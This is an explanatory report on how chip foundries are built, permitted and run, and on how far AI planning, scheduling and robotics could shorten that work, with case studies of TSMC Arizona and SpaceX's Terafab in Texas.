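# Could AI systems take over the physical work of building and running a chip foundry?

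## What it takes to build and run a chip foundry

A chip foundry is a factory that makes computer chips to other firms' designs. The word can also mean the company that owns the factory. A fab, short for fabrication plant, is any plant that makes chips on discs of silicon. The largest foundry company is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes processors for Apple and Nvidia. Most AI chips come from the leading edge, the most advanced manufacturing processes in volume production, and demand for these chips has set off a building boom. TSMC alone now plans to spend $265 billion in Arizona, according to ARY News' *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC to invest another $100bn in Arizona fabs* (2026).

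A fab needs people at every stage, starting with lawyers and permit officers, followed by builders, the installers who set up the machines, and the engineers and technicians who keep the plant running. Other firms employ thousands more to make the machines and materials that the fab buys. AI systems might take over some of this work, either by directing people or by controlling machines, but how much they could do varies widely from job to job.

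### From wafer to chip

A fab makes chips on wafers, which are discs of very pure silicon that measure 300 millimetres across in modern plants. It builds hundreds of chips together on each wafer, layer by layer. The transistors (tiny electrical switches) are at the bottom, and the metal wiring that connects them is above.

Nenni's *How to Build a $20 Billion Semiconductor Fab* sorts the work into four operations that the plant repeats many times. Layering adds a film of material, sometimes a single atom thick. Patterning cuts a shape into that film. A machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive liquid, shines light through a patterned plate called a mask, washes away the soluble part of the coating and etches the material underneath. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Doping fires charged atoms into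 the silicon to change how well it conducts electricity. Heating then repairs the damage that doping does to the crystal, using lamps that take the wafer past 1,000 degrees in seconds. Between these operations, other machines polish and measure the wafer, and clean it 200 times or more.

A leading-edge chip can need 80 or more masks and thousands of separate steps, so even rare errors at each step can ruin much of the output. If a chip goes through 1,000 steps and each step spoils one chip in a thousand, the yield (the share of chips on the wafer that work) is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent. If each step spoils only one chip in ten thousand, the yield is about 90 percent. Real defects are not spread this evenly, but the calculation gives an idea of why a fab needs machines and workers that almost never make mistakes.

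### Air, floors and water

The machines that carry out these steps, called process tools, stand in a clean room, a production hall whose air is filtered until it holds almost no particles. The strictest standard, ISO Class 1, allows no more than ten virus-sized particles per cubic metre of air (Quartz, 2026). Fans have to move a great deal of air to keep it this clean. A new clean room in New York for ASML's latest type of EUV machine changes its air more than 90 times an hour, according to Lab Design News' *Anchoring NY's $10B Plan*. Workers wear full suits to keep their hair and skin flakes off the wafers. BCG, the consulting firm, notes that leading-edge fabs automate heavily partly because machines bring in fewer contaminants than people do, so there is a case for removing workers regardless of wages.

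Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* describes a plant with four levels, only one of which is the clean room. The level above it houses fans and air-conditioning equipment. The sub-fab, below the clean room, holds thousands of pumps, transformers and power cabinets, along with the pipes that carry gases, liquids and exhaust to and from each tool. The lowest level holds the electrical panels, the chillers and the large mains that feed those pipes.

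Vibration affects the building's design just as much. A tool that prints features measured in nanometres can ruin a wafer if the floor trembles, and the strictest common standard limits floor vibration to 3.12 micrometres per second. According to STRUCTURE magazine, engineers reduce vibration by stiffening the frame, putting heavy utility equipment in a separate building, hanging pipes on springs and setting the tools on special bases. Even footsteps count as a source of vibration. Vibration also drives the choice of site, which should have few earthquakes and be well away from highways, airports and railways.

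Rinsing wafers requires far purer water than a tap supplies. Estimates of the amount range from 5 million gallons a day, an older figure, to the 10 million cited by Quartz, and treatment plants must draw in 40 to 60 percent more than the fab uses. A large fab can also use as much as 100 megawatts of power, according to Quartz. A fab therefore consists largely of pipes, ducts and cables. These services make up close to two-thirds of the cost of the building, compared with less than a fifth for a family house, so much of the labour question on the construction site is whether people or machines install them.

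### The stages of a project

A fab project starts with a site and its permits. The company's lawyers and environmental specialists prepare the applications, and public officials decide on them. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) describes the roles of federal agencies in the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency oversees air quality and hazardous waste, the Army Corps of Engineers rules on work that would fill in streams or wetlands, and the Department of the Interior has a say where endangered species or historic properties are involved. State agencies run their own reviews, and a town board may have to change the zoning.

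Design overlaps with permitting. Architects and engineers decide the layout, the structure and the route of every utility line. According to Semiconductor Digest, Herbert Blaschitz, an executive at the engineering firm Exyte, which has worked on close to 300 fabs, said that drawings in Taiwan leave out half of what Western drawings contain because the crews do the work every day and don't need the detail. Any machine that replaced those crews would need another source for the missing detail.

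The next stage is construction, which Joycelyn Yue of the builder Skanska, writing for the industry association SEMI, divides into erecting and enclosing the structure, fitting out the mechanical, electrical and plumbing systems, and installing and connecting the tools. Construction trades do most of this work, starting with concrete and steel crews, followed by electricians, pipefitters and welders who can work to clean-room rules. Yue puts the number of these workers on a large site at around 10,000 a day. According to Exyte, a big fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of work, or 15,000 to 20,000 person-years at 2,000 hours a year.

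Once the clean room is ready, the tools arrive. One EUV machine fills 40 freight containers. The equipment makers send installers to assemble and align the tools, while pipefitters and electricians hook up each tool to power, gases, chemicals, water, exhaust and data. According to Exyte, a large fab has 2,000 tools with an average of 50 connections each, which would make 100,000 connections, though Semiconductor Digest gives the total as "over 50,000".

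Once a tool is connected, the maker's engineers and the fab's own process engineers run test wafers and adjust settings until the tool meets its specification, a step called tool qualification. During the ramp that follows, the fab raises its yield and output to the planned level. Fabs usually measure output in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers that enter production each month. In normal operation, the plant needs process engineers, operators and maintenance technicians. Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Government Incentives and US Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* that an advanced logic fab needs about 3,000 of these workers in all.

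Nearly all of these stages were under way at once at TSMC's Arizona site in mid-2026. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, describes a first fab in its ramp, a second due to receive tools in the last quarter of the year, a third due to receive them in September 2027 and a fourth in site preparation. Plant Services' *TSMC to invest $100 billion to expand semiconductor manufacturing facilities in Arizona* describes construction of the second fab as "complete", although at that point the fab held no production tools and TSMC did not expect volume production until 2027. The first fab reached volume production in late 2024 and was still ramping a year and a half later. A claim that robots had "built a fab" could therefore refer to any of these points.

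### What a fab costs, and how the bill divides

Building and equipping a leading-edge fab costs between $25 billion and $35 billion, according to TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs*, which gives no source for the range. As a rough check, TSMC's latest $100 billion for Arizona is to pay for "four or more" fabs plus packaging plants. That is at most $25 billion per fab, which suggests a cost at or slightly below the bottom of the range. Higher estimates often include other costs, such as the ten years of running costs in BCG's $35 billion to $43 billion.

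Estimates differ on how much of this goes on the building. Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* puts equipment at over 80 percent of capital cost, which leaves less than 20 percent for the building. VerWey gives the building 20 to 40 percent. An Exyte executive has also put the facility at $4 billion to $6 billion out of a total of more than $20 billion. That would be 20 to 30 percent of exactly $20 billion, so the two Exyte estimates agree only if the total is a good deal higher. For example, $6 billion is 20 percent of $30 billion.

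Most of the gap comes from what each figure covers. VerWey took his range from Varas and colleagues, who looked at three types of fab in several countries. Advanced logic and advanced memory fabs cost about $20 billion each. Analog fabs use much older technology and cost about $5 billion, and a plant with cheaper tools tends to spend a larger share of its budget on the building and its pipes.

The building's share of a fab's cost also depends on location, because tools cost roughly the same everywhere while construction does not. If a fab in Taiwan has $16 billion of tools in a $4 billion building, the building is 20 percent of the total. The same building would be 33 percent of the total in the United States, where Blaschitz says it costs twice as much. Samsung's fab in Texas fits this pattern, with $6 billion of an initial $17 billion, or 35 percent, going to construction.

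Differences in bookkeeping probably explain some of the rest. Varas and colleagues assign about half of capital cost to manufacturing equipment and 20 to 40 percent to construction, which together come to less than 100 percent. Tool prices have also risen since 2020. ASML's newest EUV machines cost about $380 million each, roughly double the price of the previous generation. Tools seem to account for 70 to 80 percent of the capital cost of a new leading-edge fab, or slightly more in Asia. The 40 percent figure for construction applies to other kinds of plant.

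This split limits what automation on the building site could save. At an assumed $75 an hour, all costs included, Exyte's 30 to 40 million hours of construction labour would cost $2.3 billion to $3 billion, or 11 to 15 percent of a $20 billion plant. Finishing the plant sooner would be worth more, because a company that has spent well over $15 billion on tools earns nothing from them until they run.

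### Three levels of substitution, and a test

"AI took over the work" can describe very different situations, even within a single job such as connecting a gas line to an etching tool.

With AI-directed human labour, an AI system plans and assigns the task, a pipefitter makes a pipe connection, and the AI system checks the result, perhaps from photographs. With machines under human supervision or teleoperation, a robot makes the connection while a person watches, approves each stage or steers the robot remotely. With machines working alone, the robot receives the job, makes the connection, tests it for leaks and deals with any problems. These are working definitions, not an industry standard. They apply both to machines built for one narrow family of tasks and to general-purpose robots.

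A step counts as taken over when machines do it as well and as reliably as people, at a competitive cost, and with no people held in reserve. The first condition follows from the yield calculation above. The second excludes demonstrations that work only when someone pays far more than the going rate. The third is most often missing from announcements. If a contractor must keep a hundred welders on call in case the welding robots fail, those welders can't build anything else, and the shortage remains.

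Only machines working alone can meet the third condition. The other two levels fall short of a takeover but can still save a lot of labour. For example, one operator who supervises ten machines, each as fast as a pipefitter, frees nine pipefitters.

Maintenance, which includes repairing broken machines, is a separate step and has to pass the test on its own. BCG reports that operating fabs are extensively automated, yet most companies must keep experienced technicians on site for planned and unplanned maintenance. Wafer handling might therefore pass the test in a plant that would stop without people.

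### Three kinds of bottleneck

Even a step that passes may not speed up the project. That depends on what was holding up the critical path, the longest chain of dependent tasks, which sets the finishing date.

Scarce labour is sometimes the obstacle. Yue calls skilled labour a bigger constraint on the boom than capital or technology, with fabs and data centres competing for the same electricians. Exyte, drawing on SEMI's estimates, expects more than 60,000 American jobs in chip design and manufacturing to stay unfilled until 2030. It expects a similar number of construction workers to be needed by the end of the decade. Machines capable of doing this work would directly relieve the shortage.

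Other delays come from processes that take a fixed time, such as concrete hardening. A wafer must go through thousands of steps in order, so an engineer who changes an early step has to wait for the rest before finding out whether the finished chips work. Extra workers, human or machine, shorten these waits only if someone also finds a different process.

Some decisions belong to people by law or politics. When Samsung applied in 2014 to expand its fab in Austin, the federal review included a 30-day period for public comments and a public hearing. An AI system could perhaps have drafted the application overnight, but the comment period would still have taken 30 days unless a legislature had shortened it.

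The cause of a delay isn't always clear from the building site. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* reports that too many recent projects have waited for mechanical, electrical and plumbing systems that came late, even when the builder had ordered well in advance and the supplier had confirmed the date. A late chiller looks like a fixed delay to the builder, but the cause at the supplier's factory may be a shortage of welders, a missing part or a test that takes a set number of days. A welding robot would solve only the first of these.

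## Site, permits and public consent

Long before construction starts, a chip company has to get approval from town boards, state agencies, utilities and sometimes the federal government. Much of this work is reading, calculating and writing, so it suits today's AI systems better than most later stages do. But officials make the decisions, and for many permits they must by law wait for public comment first. *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*, a 2022 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2017 finding by presidential science advisers that permits for a large American fab can take 12 to 18 months.

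### The consents a fab needs

State and local governments grant most environmental permits in the United States, including many that federal law requires. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issues less than 5 percent of them. The time limits below come from the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act, the National Environmental Policy Act and the federal rules on air, water and waste.

| Consent | Who decides | Time |
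|---|---|---|
| Land and zoning | Town, city or county board | No common limit; months to years |
| Air permit to build | State or local air agency | One year from a complete application, for a large source of pollution |
| Air permit to operate | The same agency | Application due within a year of start-up, then up to 18 months |
| Water supply | City utility, water district or state agency | Depends on the contract or water right |
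| Waste water | State agency, or the city if the fab uses its sewers | Application 180 days before any discharge into a river |
| Filling wetlands | Army Corps of Engineers, with a state certificate | Up to a year for the certificate alone |
| Hazardous waste, gases and chemicals | State agency and local fire marshal | No storage permit if the waste leaves within 90 days; fire approval varies |
| Grid connection | Utility and grid operator | No common limit; often years for a very large user |
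| Federal environmental review | The federal agency that gives money or a permit | One year for the short form, two for the full one, with extensions |

A company can pursue most of these at once, so the total time is closer to the longest item than to the sum. The presidential advisers named the air permits as the main obstacle. A fab releases solvents, acids and fluorinated gases from its process tools, and exhaust from its boilers and backup generators. The one-year limit starts only when the agency accepts the application as complete, which can take months of questions. In Texas, the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) handles air permits, and its staff must also answer all timely and relevant public comments before an approval, according to its *Executive Director's Response to Public Comment*.

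How demanding the review is depends on how much a project would pollute, and companies design projects to stay below the thresholds. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, has asked to install 35 gas turbines near the Port of Brownsville in Texas, and it capped their nitrogen oxide emissions 1.14 tons below a federal threshold, according to The 956 Report's *35 Gas Turbines, One Data-Processing Code* (2026). Texas regulators have allowed hundreds of new pollution sources at AI data centres with no public notice or environmental review, according to The Texas Tribune's *Planned Texas data centers could emit significant pollution* (2026).

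Local offices can be slow for simpler reasons. In Malta, New York, where the chipmaker GlobalFoundries now has a fab, two town boards delayed the first development of the site by taking so long over a zoning change. In 2022, CSIS found local administrators there working out of a makeshift trailer to get through the plant's permits. AI could relieve delays caused by a shortage of clerks.

Permits also matter after the fab opens, because engineers keep changing tools and chemicals. Oregon sets one emissions limit for a whole site and lets the company change equipment without notifying the regulator, as long as the site stays under the limit. This saves more time than faster paperwork could, because the company no longer needs the paperwork. Intel saved hundreds of business days this way, according to research that CSIS cites.

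### Federal review after the reforms

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of their own decisions. The law therefore applies to a private fab only when the fab takes federal money or needs a federal permit. The full study, an environmental impact statement, took 4.5 years on average between 2013 and 2018. CSIS cites estimates that delay can cost a large project 5 percent a year, which would be about $1 billion a year for the $20 billion plant Intel was planning in Ohio.

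Congress, the White House and the Supreme Court have all reduced this burden since then. In 2022, Congress made fabs eligible for FAST-41, a programme that gives a project a coordinated federal timetable and a public page for tracking it. In 2023, it set the one- and two-year limits shown in the table. In October 2024, President Biden signed the Building Chips in America Act, which exempts a federal chip subsidy from NEPA review in any of three cases: construction began before the end of 2024, the support consists only of loans or loan guarantees, or a grant covers no more than 10 percent of the project's cost. The exemption applies only to the subsidy. A fab that fills in a wetland still needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, and that permit can trigger a NEPA review.

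The White House then withdrew the government-wide NEPA regulations in 2025 and left each agency to follow its own procedures. That May, the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a dispute over a railway in Utah. The Court told judges to defer substantially to an agency's view of how much a review needs to cover, and held that the agency need not study the effects of separate projects that the railway might encourage. Opponents of a fab can still sue over a NEPA review, but they now have fewer ways to win.

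Shorter official limits on reviews don't guarantee that construction will start quickly. Micron, the American memory maker, announced a group of fabs near Syracuse, New York, in October 2022 and broke ground in January 2026, after a joint federal and state review. Other factors also affected that date, but major work couldn't begin until the review was finished.

The EPA has also changed its position on what a company may build before it has an air permit. It long read the Clean Air Act as forbidding almost any permanent construction before then, even of parts that emit nothing. In a September 2025 letter, it told Maricopa County in Arizona, where TSMC is building its fabs, that work on such parts could start before the permit was issued, and said that a formal rule would follow. A company could then build a fab's shell while the tools and boilers that will go inside are still under review.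 But a letter is easier to reverse than a rule, and a builder who relies on it still risks putting up a shell and never getting the permit.

This flexibility helps less with a power station, where the turbines themselves cause the pollution. Fermi America, which plans a private power supply for data centres in the Texas Panhandle, needed its air permit to begin the "vertical" phase of construction, according to Modern Power Systems' *Final clean air permit secured for world's second largest private power grid*. A fab that generates its own electricity to avoid waiting for the grid therefore needs a second air permit, which may be harder to get.

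### How Taiwan prepares its sites

In Taiwan, the government bureaus that run the science parks do much of this work before a chip company asks for a site. They acquire the land, take the plan for the whole park through environmental assessment, and provide roads, water and power. A company then leases a plot. It still needs permits for its own plant, but it doesn't have to settle zoning, water and the grid connection one after another with agencies that have never dealt with a fab.

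It is hard to say how much time this saves. VerWey found that Taiwan and Japan both built fabs faster than the Americas between 1990 and 2020, but he measures from the start of construction, so his figures leave out most of the permitting. He also notes that chipmakers presumably have easier access to policymakers in their home countries, a benefit that another country can't copy by changing a law.

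Chipmakers still need local agreement under the park system. In October 2023, TSMC gave up a plan to expand into Longtan, in northern Taiwan, after residents who stood to lose their land protested, even though the government supported the expansion and TSMC is the country's most important company. The dispute came before TSMC had spent money on a building, which is an advantage of settling the land question early.

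### What AI can do, and what it can't supply

Choosing a site is largely a search through maps and records. VerWey's list of requirements includes stable ground, a large plot, steady water and power, skilled workers, transport links and room for suppliers nearby. An AI system could compare thousands of plots against these requirements and estimate what each would cost to prepare. It could also run an emissions model for hundreds of combinations of turbines and filters to look for one that stays under a threshold, as SpaceX's Brownsville design does. It could draft the application and sort public comments by subject, too.

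Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, part of the US Department of Energy, worked with OpenAI on DraftNEPABench (2026), a set of writing tasks based on federal environmental reviews. They reported that AI agents could cut drafting time by up to about 15 percent. If drafting filled half of a two-year review, that would save less than two months. Newer models may well do better, but the benchmark did not test whether agencies reached decisions sooner.

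How much AI could shorten the remaining time depends on whether the company or the agency is working on the application. Suppose a fab's permits take 15 months, five for the company to prepare its application and ten for the agency to review it. If AI cut the preparation to two weeks, the total would fall to about ten and a half months. Going much lower would require the agency to work faster too, and eventually the notice periods would become the limit. For a federal operating permit, for example, TCEQ requires the applicant to publish a newspaper notice that people may comment or request a hearing.

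In September 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) to stop issuing permits for data centres. Two campaign groups then noticed that some construction permits for data centres were still being approved automatically. TCEQ suspended those permits, shut down its entire automated filing system and required paper applications for its staff to review, according to KETR's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). A more capable AI system might have recognised which applications came from data centres, but officials would still have had to decide what counted as a data centre and answer for any mistakes.

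Federal air rules also require a "responsible official", such as a company president or plant manager, to certify after reasonable inquiry that an application is true, accurate and complete. A false certificate can lead to prosecution. An AI system can check every figure in the application, but it can't go to prison or pay a fine, so a person has to sign. Signing takes little labour, but it may take a good deal of time if the person insists on understanding thousands of pages first.

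Field surveys are slower because some can only be done in certain seasons. Surveyors looking for the endangered Indiana bat normally work between mid-May and mid-August, when the bats are in their summer habitat. A company that misses the season may have to wait for the next one. Recorders and drones could replace some of the surveyors, and AI could identify the calls, but the survey would still have to take place when the bats are there.

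The work in this stage could therefore shrink to a small legal and technical team, with AI doing most of the preparation. Under the working definitions given earlier, this would be closer to machines under human supervision than to machines working alone. A legislature could also let software approve routine permits by itself. Software is less likely to decide disputes that end in a lawsuit or a vote, because the losing side has to accept the result.

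### Terafab in Grimes County

The largest current test of these arrangements is Terafab, a chip plant that SpaceX and Tesla plan for Grimes County, a rural Texas county of about 29,000 people. Musk announced the project in March 2026, and Intel joined a few weeks later. The site surrounds the Gibbons Creek Reservoir and could cover nearly 5,000 acres. The plant would put logic chips, memory and packaging under one roof, with 100 million square feet (almost 2,300 acres) of floor space, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (2026).

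Texas counties have no general power to zone land, so Grimes County couldn't simply refuse the plant as an unsuitable use of the site. It could refuse a tax break, so the tax hearing became the main occasion for public consent. More than 210 residents came to the commissioners' meeting on June 3, according to KXXV's *Grimes County commissioners approve reinvestment zone and tax break for SpaceX project*. Quartz reported that it was the first county meeting a SpaceX representative had attended in person since the company announced Terafab. Many residents complained more about how little anyone had told them than about the plant itself.

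The commissioners approved the deal four to one. Instead of ordinary property tax, SpaceX will pay the county $10 million upfront and $20 million a year for 35 years, a total of $710 million. KWHI's *GRIMES CO. COMMISSIONERS APPROVE FULL TAX ABATEMENT FOR SPACEX FACILITY* calls this a full abatement. SpaceX's lawyer later put it at about 78 percent, presumably because the payments offset part of the saving. David Tullos, the commissioner who voted no, said the process had felt like "a capitulation", according to The American Bazaar. At the time of the vote, SpaceX said it did not yet know the project's exact footprint.

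A second tax break covers school taxes and needed the agreement of two school districts and the governor. SpaceX filed eight applications, four in each district. In June the state comptroller recommended one of them and estimated that this agreement alone would save the company about $130 million (*Recommendation for Approval for Limitation on Taxable Value of Property*, 2026). All the parties had signed by August, according to KXXV's *SpaceX Terafab representatives answer residents' questions at Grimes County Commissioners Court*. Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026) puts the state tax break at $1.66 billion. The state has also offered a $30 million grant.

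These tax agreements are the firmest part of the project, and they commit SpaceX to much less than the headlines suggest. The company gave a range of $55 billion to $119 billion for up to four phases, but it told the comptroller that it would decide after each phase whether to build the next. The first phase is worth $16.8 billion, well below the usual price of a single leading-edge fab, so it probably covers a smaller plant or only part of the equipment. Reuters' *SpaceX files plan for $55 billion Terafab chip facility in Texas* (2026) reports that, according to analysts, the output Musk describes would cost far more than $55 billion.

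The job figures differ even more. SpaceX estimated 1,800 employees in June, and in August the governor's office announced 3,000 jobs for the first phase. A study attached to SpaceX's *Project Description* assumes 617 direct jobs from 2029, though only for one of the eight applications. The legal minimum for that application is ten jobs, so a fab with almost no staff could still meet the job requirement for the school-tax break. Winning the county's support for such a fab would have been harder, because officials presented the jobs as one of the main benefits.

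The water and power plans are so far only promises. SpaceX has said that it will draw from the reservoir instead of local groundwater, reuse water in closed loops and treat its waste water on site. TechSpot reported that the company's energy manager, Riley Trettel, told residents "We're bringing our own power," meaning natural gas plants and large batteries. The county's tax vote did not approve any of these plans. Such plans need state permits, and the promises will bind SpaceX only as far as those permits or its contracts include them.

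In early December 2026 the project had barely begun construction, if it had begun at all. The headline of KXXV's *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* reports a groundbreaking, but the county officials in the story were still reviewing permits, which they described as a step towards breaking ground. SpaceX had also applied to set up a concrete plant near the reservoir. The construction window runs from December 1, 2026 to the end of 2028. SpaceX says it wants the first phase running before the end of 2027, a goal that specialists call ambitious, according to Facilities Dive. That schedule would leave about a year for work that took an average of two and a half years in the United States during the 2010s.

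Grimes County Citizens for Responsible Development, a residents' group, asked for the correspondence behind the deal, and SpaceX sued to keep some of it private. The group's lawyer says the state attorney general ordered the release of most of the records. The group has now sued the county to get them, according to KXXV's *Citizens group sues Grimes County for public records tied to SpaceX TeraFab*. The group says it has never tried to stop the project.

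### How quickly the rules could change

One could argue that these delays should count for little in a forecast, because legislatures wrote the notice periods and can shorten them. The pressure to shorten them would grow if a government saw chip supply as an emergency, or if AI made every other stage of a project much faster. States already compete on permitting speed. SpaceX told the comptroller that it had compared permitting timelines in Texas, Arizona, New Mexico and Nevada. Companies that dislike the rules in one place may build in another.

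The Texas dispute over data centres did not involve chip plants, but it shows that a governor can stop or restart a whole class of permits within weeks. Governor Abbott's letter of September 21 stopped permits across the state, including those for power plants that would never connect to the grid, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Orders TCEQ to Pause All Permit Issuance* (2026). Lawyers expected the pause to last until mid-December, but it ended in mid-November, before the grid operator had published the findings that the state was supposedly waiting for. One of the first permits afterwards went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

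The same episode weakens the claim that high stakes make permits faster. Texas had welcomed data centres for years, and the pause followed months of opposition from Democrats and Republicans worried about power, water and pollution. In November, Abbott lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to halt data-centre approvals until the legislature passed stricter laws. Many other issues will have influenced the election, but a developer who counted on friendly rules in July faced a freeze in September and the prospect of another in January.

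The rules can also be defended on their merits. A White House report that VerWey quotes says that permitting limits harm to communities and the environment, which companies don't always have a financial reason to do. If people near a plant lose their public hearing or comment period, they can still sue, vote out the officials who approved the plant or refuse to sell land, and any of these can delay a builder longer than a 30-day notice would. Grimes County is weaker evidence for this view than it may seem, because the residents there were angry and the project went ahead anyway. They gained mainly information, some of it after the vote.

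The formal waiting periods look easy to change, unlike the conflicts behind them. Permitting could therefore take a few months under a determined government or several years under a hostile one, and better AI would mainly affect the first case. Builders also have a reason to hurry while the rules favour them. Hinojosa has said that she can't stop data centres that already hold permits, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*. In the first days after the pause, Texas approved about 5 gigawatts of new gas plants for data centres, and Cleanview expected it to approve another 4 to 8 before she took office.

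## AI planning with human hands on the site

Once a company has its permits, thousands of people start work on the site, and AI could help them build faster. It could draw up the design, order the materials, decide who works where each day and check the results, while people do all the physical work. This needs only better software, so it could arrive sooner than robots that weld pipes. The time saved would depend on how much of today's building time is due to poor planning.

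### A small example of a critical path

Suppose builders need 10 months to put up a fab's structure. A single crew of pipefitters then spends 4 months on the sub-fab and 4 on the clean room. Meanwhile, a supplier takes 14 months to make and deliver the chillers. Once the pipes and chillers are in place, engineers need 3 months to start up and test the cooling.

The chain through the structure and the pipes takes 10 + 8 + 3 = 21 months, and the chain through the chillers takes 14 + 3 = 17. The first chain is the critical path, so the project takes 21 months. The chillers could arrive four months late without delaying the project.

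If the contractor hires a second crew, work on the two floors can go ahead at the same time, and the pipes take 4 months instead of 8. The project then takes 17 months. A third crew that cut the pipework to 2 months would save no more time, because the chillers would still arrive after 14 months. The only way to finish sooner would be to get the chillers earlier or test them faster.

A real project has thousands of tasks, and the critical path moves whenever a task runs late. The tasks also compete for the same crews, cranes and floor space. Even ten tasks that a crew could do in any order have more than 3.6 million possible sequences, so human planners compare only a few.

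### How generative scheduling works

Generative scheduling software searches for a better order in which to do a project's tasks. Planners start by describing the project, often by loading a digital model of the building and an existing schedule. The description must include how long each task takes, which tasks must come before it, and which crews and equipment it requires, as well as delivery dates and the space available on each floor.

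The program then simulates many possible projects. In each one, no task can start until the tasks it depends on are finished, and the work under way can never use more crews or cranes than the site has. The program can change the number of pipefitters, swap a small crane for a large one or have part of the building made off site, and calculate how each change affects the cost and the finishing date. The planners pick one of the best results.

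Contractors need to repeat the search for a plan when the site changes. They usually coordinate crews and deliveries in weekly or fortnightly meetings, but updating the plan by hand takes too long for them to compare alternatives during the meeting, according to *AI-Driven 4D BIM*. Faster software would let them compare plans there. *Guiding Large Language Models with Genetic Programming-Evolved Heuristic Knowledge* (2026) describes software that plans one task at a time. As a simulated project progresses, a program lists the tasks that could start next and the ways of doing each, and a language model chooses from the list.

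AI planning depends on accurate inputs. If planners enter ten days for a job that takes fifteen, the software will optimize the schedule around the wrong duration.

### What consultants and researchers have found

McKinsey's *Revolutionizing semiconductor fab operations with AI* describes the main published case for fabs, a large project in North America that used generative scheduling to find more than 90 possible improvements. These cut the timeline by two months, or 10 percent, and costs by 12 percent. If two months was 10 percent of the schedule, the schedule was about 20 months long and probably covered only part of the project. The 12 percent can hardly apply to the whole plant either, since a better order of work doesn't make process tools cheaper. On a $5 billion building, a 12 percent saving would be $600 million.

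McKinsey has a business interest in AI scheduling, including a commercial alliance with ALICE Technologies, which makes generative scheduling software. When it announced the alliance, McKinsey credited the method with schedules up to 20 percent shorter across more than 35 clients, and with a cut of about 40 percent at one data-centre company. The two figures are consistent only if they measure different things. Any such percentage also depends on the original schedule, because a poor one leaves more to improve.

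A planned saving may also never happen. McKinsey's *Accelerating cell manufacturing readiness with generative scheduling* describes a $4 billion battery factory that was running three to five months late, mainly because of equipment installation. The consultants modelled more than 3,000 machines, from delivery to final testing, and found over six weeks of "potential acceleration". Even if the builders achieved all of it, they would recover about half of a three-month delay and less than a third of a five-month one.

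Researchers not working for a client have also tested AI scheduling, though so far mostly in studies rather than on building sites. In *CONSTRUCTA*, Zhang and Yang (2025) used 4,340 activities from fab construction at Intel, where Yang works. They hid parts of the schedule and asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to fill them in, counting an answer as correct if either of its best two guesses was right. With little context, the model predicted start and finish dates correctly 8.4 percent of the time. With related tasks, reference material and feedback based on expert preferences, this rose to 37.3 percent. The model was correct 82.2 percent of the time on details such as a task's status, floor and trade.

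These scores measure how well the model reproduced the experts' plan. A better plan with different dates would have counted as a failure, so the test provides little evidence about whether AI could shorten a project. It does suggest that a general model has little information about a particular fab until someone supplies the details.

*R-ConstraintBench* (Jain and Wetter, 2025) tested whether nine language models could produce a schedule that broke no rules. When the rules only set the order of tasks, the best models almost always succeeded. The researchers then added deadlines, periods when equipment was unavailable and pairs of tasks that could not overlap. With these rules added, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.93 out of 1 on abstract problems, but only 0.21 on problems about moving servers between data centres with one forklift and a small crew. GPT-5 scored highest on the data-centre problems,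 at 0.66.

The models had to work without tools. An ordinary scheduling program had already confirmed that every problem had a solution, so the test would have been much easier for a model that could call such a program. Newer models would probably score higher too. But real projects are larger than most test problems. The biggest projects in one standard set used by *SCHEDBench* (2026) have 120 tasks, a small fraction of the number in Intel's data.

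None of these researchers checked how a schedule performed on a building site. A convincing test would compare how long similar projects take with and without AI planning. Until someone does this for fabs, McKinsey's 10 percent is a plausible saving from one project but a weak guide to what more capable AI could do.

### Design, purchasing and supervision

AI could also prevent delays by finding design mistakes before construction starts. Exyte sells a service called virtual commissioning, which simulates a fab's operation while engineers are still designing it. Herbert Blaschitz, the Exyte executive, told an industry meeting that this lets the company "basically commission the fab without the fab being built", according to Semiconductor Digest. If the simulation shows that a cooling system is too small, engineers can change a drawing instead of tearing out pipes. For a large German fab,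 Exyte reports lower energy use and running costs but gives no figure for months saved.

Purchasing software likewise reduces staff work more than it shortens the wait for equipment. McKinsey estimates that AI agents could cut the time staff spend finding suppliers and requesting bids by up to half, and the time they spend on contracts by up to 30 percent. If a buyer needs four weeks to order a chiller that takes 40 weeks to make, halving the buyer's work shortens the wait from 44 weeks to 42. AI would save more time if it ordered the chiller two months earlier or found another supplier with one in stock.

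AI might help more with supervision. An AI system could compare photographs of each day's work with the design and send a crew back to fix a mistake before other pipes cover it. It could also notice when a crew is waiting for a part and give that crew another job. Large sites already employ people to do this, but a supervisor can't watch 10,000 workers at once.

### How much faster other countries build

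Differences between countries show what people can already achieve with similar machines. Exyte estimates that building a fab takes about 19 months in Taiwan, 34 in Europe and 38 in the United States. All three figures start with permitting and design, but they may not end at the same point. The American and European figures run until the fab can start producing wafers, while the Taiwanese figure runs until "handover", when the builder passes the plant to its owner.

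The owner may still have a lot of work to do after handover. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman, has said it usually takes about a year from moving in the tools to starting production, according to a press report posted on SemiWiki. If all of that year came after handover, Taiwan would need 31 months, and its lead over the United States would shrink from 19 months to 7. Blaschitz says building in the West takes twice as long, which suggests he regards the figures as comparable. The true time saving could be from about a fifth to a half.

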